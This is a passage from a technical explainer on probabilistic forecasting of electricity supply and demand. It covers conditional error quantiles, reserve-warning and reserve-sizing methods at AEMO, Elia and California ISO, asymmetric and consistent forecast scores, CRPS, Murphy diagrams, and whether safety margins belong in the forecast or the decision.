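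Grouping cases by forecast temperature, forecast level, hour, season or lead time is fair because the forecaster knew all of these at the time. A good forecaster could have allowed for them, so a bias within such a group is a fault unless the forecaster deliberately forecast too high or too low.

### Estimating the distribution

The simplest method is binning. The forecaster sorts past errors into groups by hour, season and forecast level, then finds the required quantile in each group. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the groups soon become too small. Splitting a year of hourly forecasts by 24 hours, four seasons and ten forecast levels gives 960 groups with about nine errors each, too few to estimate a 95% quantile. The margin also jumps when the forecast moves from one group to the next.

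Quantile regression avoids the jumps by making the quantile a function of the conditions. The forecaster chooses the function that minimises pinball loss. For the 95% quantile of the error, each megawatt by which an error exceeds the fitted value counts 19 times as much as each megawatt by which it falls below. The result might be

margin = 50 MW + 0.2 × solar forecast

This gives a margin of 50 MW at night and 250 MW when the solar forecast is 1,000 MW. All the data help to estimate the two numbers, so the method needs far fewer observations than binning. But the function may have the wrong shape. Solar output is often hardest to predict under broken cloud, when the forecast is in the middle of its range. A straight line would then give too small a margin in the middle and too large a one at the top, even if it covered 95% of errors overall.

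Pinson and colleagues used a method called adapted resampling, which works like binning with overlapping groups. They divided the range of wind output into five triangular sets, so that a forecast between the centres of two sets belongs partly to each. If the centres were at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of capacity, a forecast of 60% would belong 0.6 to the set centred at 50% and 0.4 to the set centred at 75%, and the method would draw its past errors from the two sets in those proportions. Pinson and colleagues used samples of 300 errors and repeated the draw 50 times to make the quantiles steadier. The method doesn't assume a normal distribution, and it suits a quantity with upper and lower limits.

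Conformal methods start from the model's past errors on data that the forecaster didn't use to fit it. To get a 95% margin from 99 such errors, the forecaster takes the 95th smallest. The next error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding this margin if it comes from the same process as the others and the order of the errors carries no information. This holds for any shape of error distribution, however poor the forecasting model.

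The guarantee applies to the average over all situations. In the example of calm and volatile days, a conformal method applied to the raw errors would give the single margin of 64 MW with enough data. The forecaster can improve on this by first dividing each error by the standard deviation expected that day. The scaled errors have a 99% quantile of about 2.33, and multiplying it by the standard deviations of 5 and 50 MW gives the separate margins of 12 and 116 MW. The forecaster can also fit a quantile regression first and then use the conformal method to widen its margins if they tend to be too small.

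Errors in consecutive hours tend to be similar, which breaks the method's assumption that their order doesn't matter. Adaptive versions raise the margin after an error exceeds it and lower it slowly otherwise. This can keep the long-run failure rate close to the target, but the margin rises only after a failure.

### Checking the result

A reliable, or well-calibrated, 95% margin covers the error 95% of the time. Pinson and colleagues compared each quantile's stated probability with how often the outturn fell below it at the Danish wind farm whose power they traded in simulation. The differences ranged from −1.8 to +0.3 percentage points. These are averages over 43 forecast hours and all kinds of weather, so they don't show whether the distributions were equally reliable when the farm was near full output.

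Reliability alone isn't enough to judge a forecast, since the single margin of 64 MW in the earlier example is perfectly reliable overall even though it is the same in every situation. Pinson and colleagues also look at sharpness (the average width of the prediction intervals) and resolution (how much that width varies between situations). A forecaster can often correct poor reliability afterwards by adjusting the probabilities, but poor resolution is harder to fix because the method has failed to distinguish easy situations from difficult ones.

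Variation in width doesn't prove good resolution either, since the intervals might widen on the wrong days. Checking separate groups of hours that the forecaster could have identified in advance would show whether they do, as in Granger's test for biased forecasts.

### Low-reserve warnings in Australia

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the main grid in eastern and southern Australia. It uses a conditional error distribution to decide when to warn that reserves may run low. AEMO's *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines*, in force since June 2024, set out the method. For each mainland region and half-hour, AEMO first forecasts the excess supply:

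excess supply = capacity of power stations and storage + available imports + output of large wind and solar farms − demand

The error is the forecast excess minus the actual excess, so a positive error means that the region had less to spare than AEMO expected. It includes late changes in power station availability and errors in forecasting demand, wind and sunshine. Because AEMO studies the combined error, it doesn't have to work out separately how often these problems occur together.

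AEMO then uses quantile regression to estimate the 95% quantile of this error, which it calls the forecast uncertainty measure. The estimate depends on:

- how far ahead the forecast is
- the forecast temperature and sunshine
- the forecast output of large wind and solar farms
- the current error in the demand forecast
- the current mix of coal, gas and hydro generation
- the date and time

AEMO calculates the measure for forecasts from half an hour to 72 hours ahead and sets it to zero beyond that.

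AEMO forecasts a second-level "lack of reserve" if the expected reserve is smaller than either this uncertainty measure or the loss from the largest single failure it considers credible. Suppose the expected reserve is 800 MW and the largest such failure would remove 700 MW. AEMO would issue no second-level warning on a day when the uncertainty measure is 500 MW, but it would on a day when the measure is 900 MW, because forecast errors alone would then have more than a 5% chance of using up the reserve.

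Before June 2024, AEMO used a Bayesian network, a model that sorted each condition into bins and estimated the probability of each range of errors from past combinations of conditions. The marked-up version of AEMO's *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) includes the model's description as deleted text. A six-hour-ahead forecast might have had an uncertainty measure of 200 MW if made at 10 p.m. for 4 a.m., but 300 MW if made at 10 a.m. for 4 p.m.

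AEMO changed the model mainly to stop depending on an outside software supplier. It also added the date and time as an input to account for the uncertainty of solar output. The draft of AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) compares the two models on data for 2023. The new one gave lower margins at night on average and better reflected the fall in uncertainty as the sun sets. It would have produced second-level warnings on eight fewer days in New South Wales, five fewer in South Australia and one fewer in Queensland. The number didn't change in Victoria or Tasmania.

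The models differed more on some days than the totals show. In South Australia, the old model would have triggered warnings for 21 half-hours on 26 June and 19 on 17 August, while the new one would have triggered none on either day. On 19 July the new model would have triggered five and the old one none, probably because the new model allowed for uncertain solar output around midday. Most of the differences were in forecasts made at least a day ahead. The comparison counts only warnings, so it doesn't show which model's margin came closer to covering the error 95% of the time.

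### The dispute over 95%

A warning can lead AEMO to call on expensive emergency reserve contracts. According to AEMO's final *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024), Shell Energy, the Clean Energy Council and the Energy Users Association of Australia asked AEMO to replace the 95% quantile with the 50% quantile. They argued that 95% caused too many false alarms and that 50% would give over- and under-forecasts equal weight.

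Giving too little and too much margin equal weight makes sense only if the two errors cost about the same. Under the newsvendor rule, the 95% quantile is right when a megawatt too little costs 19 times as much as a megawatt too much. If AEMO's errors are roughly symmetric around zero, their 50% quantile is close to zero and would rarely if ever exceed the loss from the largest single failure. Switching to it would in practice have removed forecast uncertainty from the warnings. AEMO kept the 95% quantile and postponed the question to a wider review.

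In that review, the Justice and Equity Centre's *ST PASA Replacement Project* (2026), a submission from a consumer group, accepts that the risks of avoidable payments and involuntary load shedding are asymmetric. But it says unnecessary warnings have cost consumers a lot, and asks AEMO to set the thresholds as close as possible to a "risk-neutral" level. A risk-neutral operator minimises expected cost, which could still mean using a quantile well above 50%. To find that quantile, AEMO would need to estimate the costs of a false alarm and a missed shortage.

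AEMO's *Consultation on ST PASA Replacement Project Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2026) gives 17 July 2026 as the consultation's end date and 31 March 2027 as the target start date for the new rules.

### Reserve in Belgium and California

AEMO uses its measure to trigger warnings, while Elia uses a similar approach to decide how much reserve to buy in Belgium. EU rules require enough reserve to cover imbalances at least 99% of the time in each direction, and at least enough to cover the largest single failure. An operator could meet the 99% requirement with a fixed amount based on a year of past imbalances, but it would then have the same problem as the operator with the single 64 MW margin.

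Elia's *Public consultation on the LFC block operational agreement and the LFC Means* (2019) proposed recalculating the amount of manually activated reserve every day. Elia (2023) then consulted on extending the approach to automatic reserve, which responds faster, and using a feedback loop to adjust the estimates. Elia (2024) gives 1 October 2024 as the start date for the new method and includes a fallback procedure for sizing automatic reserve.

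The machine-learning algorithms listed by Elia (2023) include k-means, which sorts past periods into groups with similar conditions. Each period goes into the group whose average conditions are closest to its own. The operator can then estimate tomorrow's errors from the group that tomorrow most resembles. K-means is a form of binning that sets the boundaries from the data, so fewer groups cover combinations that hardly ever occur, such as strong sunshine at 6 a.m. in January.

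Even a reserve that covers 99% of imbalances leaves about 88 hours a year uncovered in each direction. Elia has a separate procedure for finding more reserve when an event exceeds what its sizing method allowed for. Elia can use it from the day before until shortly before delivery.

The uncovered hours are unevenly spread. In its summer outlook, Elia (2026) tested how the Belgian system would cope with extreme forecast errors and unexpected breakdowns, and found shortages of downward flexibility in spring and summer, typically at weekends with low demand, little wind and strong sunshine. Solar output is then high and there is less wind output to turn down, so an under-forecast of sunshine adds to the surplus when the operator has fewer ways to remove it. Elia expects to need last-resort measures in these cases.

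California ISO, which runs most of California's grid, began using quantile regression in February 2023 to set requirements for its flexible ramping product. This reserve covers changes in the net demand forecast between the 15-minute and 5-minute markets. The upward requirement aims to cover shortages in 97.5% of intervals, and the downward requirement does the same for surpluses. California ISO previously took both quantiles from recent days at the same hour, so a cloudy afternoon and a clear one had the same requirements.

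The new method first uses regressions to relate errors in demand, wind and solar output to their forecasts, which gives a margin for each. The worst errors seldom happen together, so adding the three margins would give too much reserve, as would adding margins for forecast errors and breakdowns. California ISO therefore fits another regression to the error in net demand.

### Too little data in the tail

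The more situations a forecaster distinguishes, the fewer past errors there are for each. Five years of half-hourly data contain about 87,600 errors for each lead time. About 4,380 of them exceed the 95% quantile and 88 exceed the 99.9% quantile. If the data are divided equally among 20 situations, each has about 219 errors above its 95% quantile and about four above its 99.9% quantile, and all four might come from one long storm.

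Forecasters can respond by distinguishing fewer situations. When AEMO built the Bayesian network, it tested prices, rainfall, humidity and wind speed forecasts, among other conditions, but left them out because they made little difference. AEMO explained that removing such conditions simplified the calculation and left a larger sample for each remaining combination.

They can also use the situation to set only the width of the distribution and estimate its shape from all the data, as in the conformal example with scaled errors. This gives far more observations for estimating the tail. It works if errors on volatile days look like larger versions of errors on calm days, but not for a wind farm near full output, where the distribution has a different shape.

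For very rare events, operators often combine a statistical estimate with a fixed minimum. AEMO's warnings and the EU's reserve rules both account for the largest single failure, however small the estimated forecast error. The operator can then use a moderate quantile, such as 95%, to vary the margin from day to day, instead of relying on an estimated 99.9% quantile that might be badly wrong.

A sudden change in an estimate may also come from a software fault, so AEMO limits how far its uncertainty measure can move. For New South Wales, the upper limit rises from 759 MW for forecasts half an hour ahead to 2,652 MW for those two days ahead. For periods within the next 18 hours, the measure can rise by no more than 19 MW from one calculation to the next. These limits prevent absurd results but delay the response to a real change. If a storm raised the true uncertainty by 190 MW, the measure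 would take ten calculations to catch up.

### Changing power systems

Past forecast errors come from a grid that has since changed. Suppose a region's solar capacity doubles steadily over five years. Its average capacity over that period is 75% of its final capacity. If errors grow in proportion to capacity, a distribution based on all five years will understate current solar errors by about a quarter.

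A forecaster can correct for this by dividing each past error by the capacity at the time and multiplying by today's capacity. This assumes errors stay the same percentage of capacity, which may not be true. New solar farms in other places make the total easier to predict because clouds don't cover them all at once, while a cluster of new farms in one valley makes it harder to predict.

The conditions that affect forecast error can also change. AEMO considered distinguishing day from night when it built its first model, but left this out of the final version. Six years later, it added the date and time as inputs because of solar power. A model that was well calibrated when its designers chose the inputs may therefore become unreliable in particular hours, even if its overall failure rate still looks right.

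Using only recent data reduces these problems but leaves fewer extreme events to learn from, as US operators found during Winter Storm Elliott. AEMO has data going back to 2012 but typically uses the last five years, and it retrains its model every three months.

Retraining only partly updates the model. AEMO expects an improvement in its forecasting systems to show up in the uncertainty measure after the next retraining, but if every observation has equal weight, three months of new data make up only 5% of a five-year sample. If an upgrade halved all the errors, most of the data would still come from the old system for two and a half years, and AEMO would hold larger margins than it needed. The delay is more dangerous when errors are growing, because the margins are then too small. Giving recent errors more weight would shorten the delay but reduce the effective sample size in the tail.

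## Scoring forecasts when the two errors cost different amounts

Users of energy forecasts score them to choose between suppliers and to decide whether a new model is worth adopting. The case for an asymmetric score has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Operational forecasts exist to improve decisions.
2. Over- and under-forecasts of the same size cost different amounts.
3. A symmetric score can therefore rank forecasts in a different order from their costs.
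4. So an evaluation should include an asymmetric score.

### Testing the premises

Mayer and Yang hold that a forecast has no intrinsic value and becomes valuable only by influencing someone's decision. But people also score forecasts for other reasons. A researcher developing a general method may not know who will use it, and a control room may track RMSE just to notice when a data feed breaks. In the first edition of IEA Wind's *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions*, Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues (2019) accept a single average metric for this kind of monitoring but advise against using it as the main test.

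The second premise is often true, but each user has to check it. In the evening, a shortage can cost five times as much as a surplus, but at four in the morning it can cost less. In the 2024 British trading competition, the two errors cost a team the same if it had estimated the price spread correctly.

The third premise is only that the two rankings can differ, so one example proves it. When the wind farm in the newsvendor example cut its commitment from 100 MW to 80.7 MW, its RMSE rose but its expected cost fell. It is harder to say how often this happens with real forecasting models.

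### A solar forecasting study

*An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (August 2026) reports a case at an electric car charging station in Southampton, England. The researchers had about a year of hourly output data from solar panels with a peak of roughly 1.7 kW. They trained five models and combined them with weights that minimised squared error on separate data.

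The score is the total penalty, at r for every unit of over-forecast and 1 for every unit of under-forecast, divided by the energy the panels produced. In one test, the models were trained on days from the whole year and tested on other days chosen at random. In the other, they were trained only on earlier days and tested on later ones.

| Test | Model | RMSE (W) | Cost at r = 1 | Cost at r = 3 |
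|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random days | Combination | 139.9 | 0.316 | 0.668 |
| Random days | Normalised model | 150.4 | 0.314 | 0.587 |
| Random days | Neural network | 150.2 | 0.364 | 0.749 |
| Later days | Combination | 194.3 | 0.448 | 0.752 |
| Later days | Normalised model | 197.9 | 0.440 | 0.653 |
| Later days | Neural network | 211.2 | 0.651 | 1.316 |

The "normalised model" predicts output relative to what the sunlight on the panels would suggest. On random days, its RMSE was 7.5% higher than the combination's, but at r = 3 its errors cost 12% less. On later days, its RMSE was 2% higher and its errors cost 13% less. The neural network had almost the same RMSE as the normalised model on random days, but its errors cost 28% more.

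Asymmetry explains most of the disagreement, but part of it comes from RMSE's extra weight on large errors. At r = 1, where the cost is the absolute error, the normalised model already had a lower cost, though by less than 2%.

At constant prices, MAE and bias together determine the cost, so a model's costs at two values of r are enough to work out its bias. On random days the combination over-forecast by about 4% of the energy produced, and the normalised model under-forecast by about 4%. The normalised model may have under-forecast partly because the researchers capped the values they trained it on, and 10% of daylight observations were above the cap. It was therefore cheaper largely because its bias happened to be in the less expensive direction. If under-forecasts had instead cost three times as much as over-forecasts, the normalised model would have cost 0.67 and the combination 0.60.

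The researchers call their penalty a simplified proxy. It ignores storage and charging demand and doesn't represent any particular market or charging station. The models also used weather data compiled afterwards. When the researchers used weather forecasts made 24 hours ahead instead, the combination's daylight RMSE rose by 13.1% on random days and 4.2% on later days. They say the findings may not apply to other sites or longer records.

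Another limitation is that none of the models was designed to predict the 25% quantile, which is the cheapest commitment at r = 3. The study shows which forecast would have cost less if the station had used it unchanged, but not which would have cost less after someone had adjusted both for the prices.

### Consistent scores

A score is consistent for a quantity, such as the mean or a given quantile, if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting that quantity. If t is the requested quantity, x is any other number the forecaster might report and Y is the uncertain outturn, a consistent score S satisfies

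E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)]

A score is consistent for a quantity, such as the mean, if reporting that quantity from the forecaster's own predictive distribution minimizes the expected score under that distribution. Squared error is consistent for the mean, absolute error for the median, and pinball loss for the quantile at its stated probability. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) explains that a consistent score rewards forecasters for truthfully reporting what their predictive distribution implies.

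Gneiting shows how results can mislead when the forecast and the error metric don't match. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a very volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The "statistician" knew exactly how the simulation worked and reported the true mean each day, while the "optimist" always said 5 and the "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician easily won on squared error, with 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61, but the pessimist won on absolute error, with 0.96 against 0.97. The values were usually small with occasional large spikes, so the median was less than half the mean. Using the statistician's knowledge to forecast the median instead reduced the absolute error to 0.86.

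The same thing can happen with a wind farm. Suppose forecaster A has better information than forecaster B, so that the outturn is normally distributed around A's mean forecast with a standard deviation of 20 MW and around B's with a standard deviation of 25 MW. The table shows the scores when each reports either the mean or the 1/6 quantile, which is the best commitment at prices of 50 and 10.

| Forecaster | Reports | RMSE (MW) | Pinball loss at 1/6 (MW) |
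|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean | 20.0 | 8.0 |
| A | 1/6 quantile | 27.8 | 5.0 |
| B | Mean | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| B | 1/6 quantile | 34.8 | 6.2 |

A has better information than B, but B scores better on RMSE when A reports the quantile and B the mean, and on pinball loss when they report the reverse. In both cases, the score penalises A for reporting a quantity it isn't designed to evaluate, which hides A's better information. When both report the same quantity, A scores better on the metric that matches it.

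Solar forecasts show a milder version of this conflict. Mayer and Yang examined 32,400 sets of day-ahead forecasts, each from a different chain of physical models, and no set had both the lowest MAE and the lowest RMSE. The set with the lowest RMSE had an RMSE skill score of 36.1%, compared with 33.7% for the set with the lowest MAE. They think several metrics can be informative, as long as the final verdict is based on the one that matches the forecaster's aim. They also cite a stricter view that it makes no sense to score one set of forecasts with several metrics.

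If a user asked for the mean, it is unfair to judge the forecaster by pinball loss at the 1/6 quantile. The user can still use that loss to estimate what it would cost to act on the mean forecast unchanged. A user who wants to rank suppliers by that score should tell them the quantile before they forecast.

### Pinball loss and the continuous ranked probability score

Pinball loss at the user's quantile is the simplest asymmetric score. Multiplying it by the sum of the two prices gives the cost, so A's loss of 5.0 MW in the table corresponds to 5.0 × 60 = 300 an hour. The score evaluates a forecast for only one price ratio and does not assess the rest of the predictive distribution.

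The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the whole distribution. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outturn will be x or less, and y is the outturn,

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(y ≤ x)]² dx

where 1(y ≤ x) is 1 if the outturn is at or below x and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is also twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles, so it covers every price ratio at once. (The 2024 competition used an approximation, the average over nine quantiles.) Lower is better, the units are megawatts, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error.

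Unlike RMSE, the CRPS penalizes overconfidence. If a forecaster gets the mean right but states a standard deviation of 10 MW when it is really 20 MW, the expected CRPS is worse than it would be with the correct standard deviation, while the RMSE of the mean forecast is unchanged.

| Score | Correct standard deviation | Overconfident forecaster | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE of the mean (MW) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0% |
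| CRPS (MW) | 11.3 | 12.2 | 8% |
| Pinball loss at 1/6 (MW) | 5.0 | 5.7 | 13% |
| Pinball loss at 99% (MW) | 0.53 | 1.44 | 171% |

This forecaster would be far worse for an operator who used the 99% quantile to protect against high demand, but its CRPS is only 8% higher. The CRPS averages losses across quantiles, and most of those quantiles are near the middle of the distribution, where the width makes little difference.

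Weighted forms of the CRPS deal with this by emphasising part of the distribution:

- Quantile-weighted CRPS = 2 ∫ v(q) × (pinball loss at q) dq, where v(q) is larger for the quantiles that matter most to the user.
- Threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) × [F(x) − 1(y ≤ x)]² dx, where w(x) is larger at the output levels that matter most.

If a grid is at risk only when wind output falls below 60 MW, the user could set the weight w(x) to 1 below 60 MW and 0 above it. The score would then penalise a forecaster both for missing low output and for giving it too high a probability when it didn't happen.

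The user must choose these weights in advance and apply them to quantiles or output levels. Weighting each day's score by the outturn is a problem because it changes the best forecast, as Gneiting proves. For the wind farm whose output is equally likely to be 20, 50, 55, 60 or 140 MWh, the best forecast under squared error is the mean, 65 MWh. If the evaluator counts the error three times whenever the outturn is 20 MWh, the best forecast falls to 365/7, or about 52 MWh. Scoring forecasters only on days with shortages is an extreme case of such weighting.

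Users who still need a single number can't rely on the CRPS alone. Mayer and Yang warn that a distribution with a lower CRPS doesn't always produce a single-number forecast with a lower MAE or RMSE.

### Murphy diagrams

An average over all price ratios can also hide differences between users. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proposed a chart, the Murphy diagram, to show these differences. The diagram is easiest to understand for forecasts of a yes-or-no event.

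Suppose shortages occur on 10 days out of 100, and each costs 100 unless the operator has started a standby station. Forecaster A gives a 30% chance of a shortage on 20 days, with shortages on six of them, and a 5% chance on the other 80, with shortages on four. Forecaster B gives an 80% chance on five days, with shortages on four of them, and a 6.3% chance on the other 95, with shortages on six. Both forecasters are well calibrated. The operator should start the station whenever the probability of a shortage exceeds the cost of starting the station divided by the loss it would prevent.

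| Cost of starting the station | Cost–loss ratio | Total cost with A | Total cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 600 | 650 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 800 | 700 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 850 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for a shortage, 0 for none), so lower is better. B scores 0.064 and A scores 0.080. But an operator with a cheap standby station should choose A, because it identifies more of the shortages.

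A Murphy diagram plots the extra cost of each forecast, compared with perfect foresight, against the cost–loss ratio. In this example the curves cross at about 0.13. If one curve were never above the other, its forecast would be at least as good for every user.

For a quantile forecast of output, the horizontal axis shows a decision threshold instead of the cost–loss ratio. Let x be the forecast, y the outturn, q the quantile's probability and θ the threshold. The score is

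- 1 − q if y ≤ θ < x
- q if x ≤ θ < y
- 0 otherwise

An error counts only if it puts the forecast and the outturn on different sides of the threshold θ. Suppose an operator starts a standby station when forecast wind output is 60 MW or less. A forecast of 90 MW and an outturn of 70 MW lead to the same decision, so the 20 MW error costs nothing. The diagram plots the average score for every θ, so it shows the output levels at which a forecast makes costly mistakes, for one fixed price ratio. The area under the curve is the pinball loss. Comparing forecasts at other price ratios requires a separate diagram for each quantile, so each forecast must be a predictive distribution.

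Pinball loss is only one of many consistent scores for a quantile, and these scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Ehm and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, all of them are weighted sums of the simple threshold scores above. If one forecast's curve in these diagrams is lower than another's at every threshold, it therefore scores better on every consistent score.

### Users with different or unknown costs

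One forecast often serves several users, and no single asymmetric score suits them all. Möhrlen and colleagues suggest buying separate forecasts, each optimised for one application. Gneiting similarly recommends letting competition entrants submit a different number for each target. A supplier could instead follow Granger's advice and provide the whole predictive distribution.

A user who doesn't know the price ratio can compare costs over a range of ratios. The next table shows this comparison for the solar study's random-day test, with the cheaper error priced at 1.

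| Over-forecast price : under-forecast price | Combination | Normalised model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 3 : 1 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 5 : 1 | 1.02 | 0.86 |

The ranking changes when an over-forecast costs about 0.95 times as much as an under-forecast. A station owner who is confident that over-forecasts cost more can therefore choose the normalised model without knowing how much more. An owner who can't tell which error costs more can use a symmetric score, as the sellers in the Nordic market do.

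### Comparing sites

A fixed price ratio lets users compare costs between sites with different prices. Dividing each cost by that of a benchmark forecast, as in a skill score, partly adjusts for differences in weather. In the solar study, the normalised model's errors cost 29% less than those of smart persistence at r = 3 on random days, and the combination's errors cost 19% less.

The benchmark must predict the same quantity as the forecast. Suppose using forecaster A's 1/6 quantile costs 300 an hour and the benchmark is as good as forecaster B. Using the benchmark's mean costs 598 an hour, so A appears to save 50%. Using the benchmark's 1/6 quantile instead costs 375, which reduces A's saving to 20%. Mayer and Yang make the same point about MAE skill scores, which need a benchmark optimised for MAE.

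They also propose a "potential" RMSE skill score:

1 − √[(1 − ρ²) / (1 − γ²)]

Here ρ is the correlation between forecasts and outturns, and γ is the correlation between each outturn and the earlier one that a persistence forecast would use. This measure is the skill a forecast would have after the best linear correction for RMSE. With it, the gap between the two solar forecasts is 0.3 percentage points instead of 2.5. But a badly biased forecast can still score well, and Mayer and Yang advise caution in using the measure for high or low quantiles.

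### Suppliers who exploit the score

Any score can distort a supplier's behaviour if it affects payment. Möhrlen and colleagues warn that suppliers judged on average error have an incentive to smooth their forecasts. In one of their examples, a forecast that predicts the right size and speed of a change in wind output, but at the wrong time, has a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.08, while one that gets the speed wrong has an MAE of 0.05. A user who needs warning of sudden changes might still prefer the forecast with the higher MAE.

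An asymmetric score gives suppliers a reason to shift their forecasts toward the error with the smaller penalty. This is appropriate if the contract asks for a quantile, but a user who mistakes the forecast for a mean and adds a safety margin will adjust for the unequal costs twice. Consistent scores remove the reward for reporting anything other than the requested quantity, but a cap on penalty payments can restore it, because a supplier that has already reached the maximum loses nothing more by gambling on an extreme forecast.

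Consistency also doesn't prevent suppliers from choosing which forecasts to deliver. Suppose a supplier's error is 5 MW in 90 ordinary hours and 30 MW in 10 difficult ones. Its MAE is 7.5 MW, but submitting nothing in the difficult hours cuts this to 5 MW. Möhrlen and colleagues also describe suppliers who wait until after the deadline and then replace their forecast with one that uses newer data, and say that such cheating is "not that uncommon" where the rules allow it.

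One way to handle missing forecasts is to drop those hours for every supplier. This scores all suppliers on the same hours, but a supplier can still remove difficult hours from everyone's test by not submitting forecasts for them. Filling the gaps with a poor benchmark forecast would give suppliers a reason to submit forecasts for every hour.

### Current guidance

Möhrlen and colleagues say that no metric is best for every purpose. Ideally, the user should write down a cost function that converts each error into its consequences. If that isn't feasible, they recommend a set of metrics weighted by importance. The set should include at least bias, and MAE and RMSE divided by capacity, all calculated over at least three months and preferably a year. They also recommend treating large positive and negative errors separately, and splitting errors by lead time, time of day, power level and weather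 type.

The guidance therefore supports the argument for asymmetric scores, but its minimum set doesn't include one. Its advice on trading is also too simple. It says that MAE is more informative than squared error because the cost of an error is usually proportional to its size. That justifies MAE only if over- and under-forecasts cost the same. Also, squared error was the right loss in the British competition. Elsewhere the guidance acknowledges that MAE suits symmetric costs and that real costs are usually more complex.

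The second edition of IEA Wind's *Recommended Practice on Renewable Energy Forecast Solution Selection* (2022) adds advice on evaluating probabilistic forecasts. It also encourages users to check whether their metrics give suppliers an incentive to forecast what users value most. These recommendations are not binding. IEA Wind's *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions* (2024) says the industry has no standards for evaluating forecasts. In October 2023, a working group of the International Electrotechnical Commission agreed to develop a standard with IEA Wind.

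### A reporting template

A short report could meet most of the objections by including the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Target | The quantity requested, such as the mean or a named quantile, and a score consistent for it |
| Overall errors | MAE and bias as a share of capacity, for the forecast and a benchmark |
| Errors by situation | MAE, bias and the number of hours for each lead time, forecast level, time of day and forecast weather type |
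| Large errors | How often over-forecasts and under-forecasts exceed a stated size, counted separately |
| Cost | Average cost at price ratios of 1:5, 1:3, 1:1, 3:1 and 5:1, and any ratio at which the ranking changes |
| Missing forecasts | How many there were, and what the evaluator used instead |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for each difference between forecasts |

For a predictive distribution, the report should also include the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and how often the actual value fell below each forecast quantile. The situations should be ones the forecaster could have identified in advance.

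Reporting MAE and bias for each situation lets users apply their own prices. If a forecast has an MAE of 10 MW and a bias of +4 MW in the evening, its average over-forecast is 7 MW and its average under-forecast is 3 MW. At prices of 50 for over-forecasting and 10 for under-forecasting, the errors cost 380 an hour. If the forecast has the same MAE but a bias of −4 MW at night, when the two prices are swapped, the errors again cost 380 an hour. Over the whole day the two biases would partly cancel, and an average price would give the wrong cost.

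Reporting an interval matters because forecast errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar. Möhrlen and colleagues estimate that weather stays correlated for three or four days, so 90 to 120 days of data contain only about 30 independent observations. In the solar study's test on later days, the combination's daylight RMSE was 2.9% lower than smart persistence's. But when the researchers repeatedly resampled whole days, the 95% interval for that difference ran from 6.3% worse to 11.4% better. They gave no interval for the differences in commitment cost.

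## Whether to build the safety margin into the forecast or the decision

At prices of 50 for a shortfall and 10 for a surplus, a wind farm with a mean forecast of 100 MW and a standard deviation of 20 MW should commit 80.7 MW. The forecaster could issue 80.7 MW as the forecast, with the margin against a shortfall already included, or issue the whole predictive distribution and let the trader or their software work out the margin.

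Both methods lead to the same commitment here because there is one decision about one uncertain quantity, and the forecaster and trader agree on the prices and the distribution. If they disagree about either, the commitments will differ. The methods can also give different results when one forecast has to guide several decisions. A grid operator may need both upward and downward reserve, but a single shifted forecast of net demand can't provide for both. Raising the forecast makes the operator start more power stations, which helps in a shortage but makes a surplus harder to absorb.

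### Adding the margin twice

If the forecaster issues 80.7 MW and the trader mistakes it for the mean, the trader will subtract another 19.3 MW. The table shows the effect of more people applying the same margin.

| Margins | Commitment (MW) | Average shortfall (MWh) | Average surplus (MWh) | Expected cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 479 |
| One | 80.7 | 1.8 | 21.1 | 300 |
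| Two | 61.3 | 0.2 | 38.9 | 399 |
| Three | 42.0 | 0.01 | 58.1 | 581 |

The second margin saves about 79 an hour in shortfalls but adds 178 in surpluses. Two margins still cost less than none at these prices, but this advantage shrinks as the two prices get closer. If a surplus costs 25 instead of 10, the expected cost is 598 with no margin, 545 with one and 592 with two, so the second margin cancels nearly all the savings from the first.

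The trader can't work out the margin from the forecast alone. A forecast of 80.7 MW could come from a mean of 100 MW and a standard deviation of 20 MW, or from a mean of 90 MW and a standard deviation of 9.6 MW. Labelling the number as a 1/6 quantile would prevent the mistake.

### Reasons to choose each method

The best argument for a shifted forecast is that it works with the software operators already have. A conventional scheduling program takes one number for each hour and treats it as certain. To use a predictive distribution, the operator needs a stochastic program, which minimizes average cost over many scenarios, each a possible course of the next day. *Learning to Solve Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problems with Quality Guarantees* (2026) notes that describing wind and solar uncertainty accurately takes a large number of scenarios, and the problem can then take longer to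 solve than the day-ahead market allows.

A forecaster can also learn a suitable shift directly from past costs, without first estimating a distribution. This helps when the cost depends on limits that a simple loss function ignores, such as those of the battery Meng and colleagues studied.

The best argument for a predictive distribution is that it keeps what the forecaster knows about the weather separate from what the user knows about costs. Each user can choose a margin, change it when prices change, and check whether the stated probabilities were right. Stochastic programming can also produce decisions that no single forecast would lead to, such as leaving a battery half full to cover a shortage or absorb a surplus.

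### How decision-focused training works

Decision-focused training is a way to learn the shift from past costs. The training program repeats four steps, which Xu and Teng set out as a short loop:

1. **Forecast.** The model uses past weather data and its current parameters to produce a forecast.
2. **Optimise.** A scheduling program chooses the cheapest schedule for that forecast, as the operator would have done.
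3. **Observe the cost.** The program compares the schedule with the actual outturn, makes the necessary corrections and adds up the cost.
4. **Pass the gradient back.** The program works out how the cost would change if each parameter changed slightly, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

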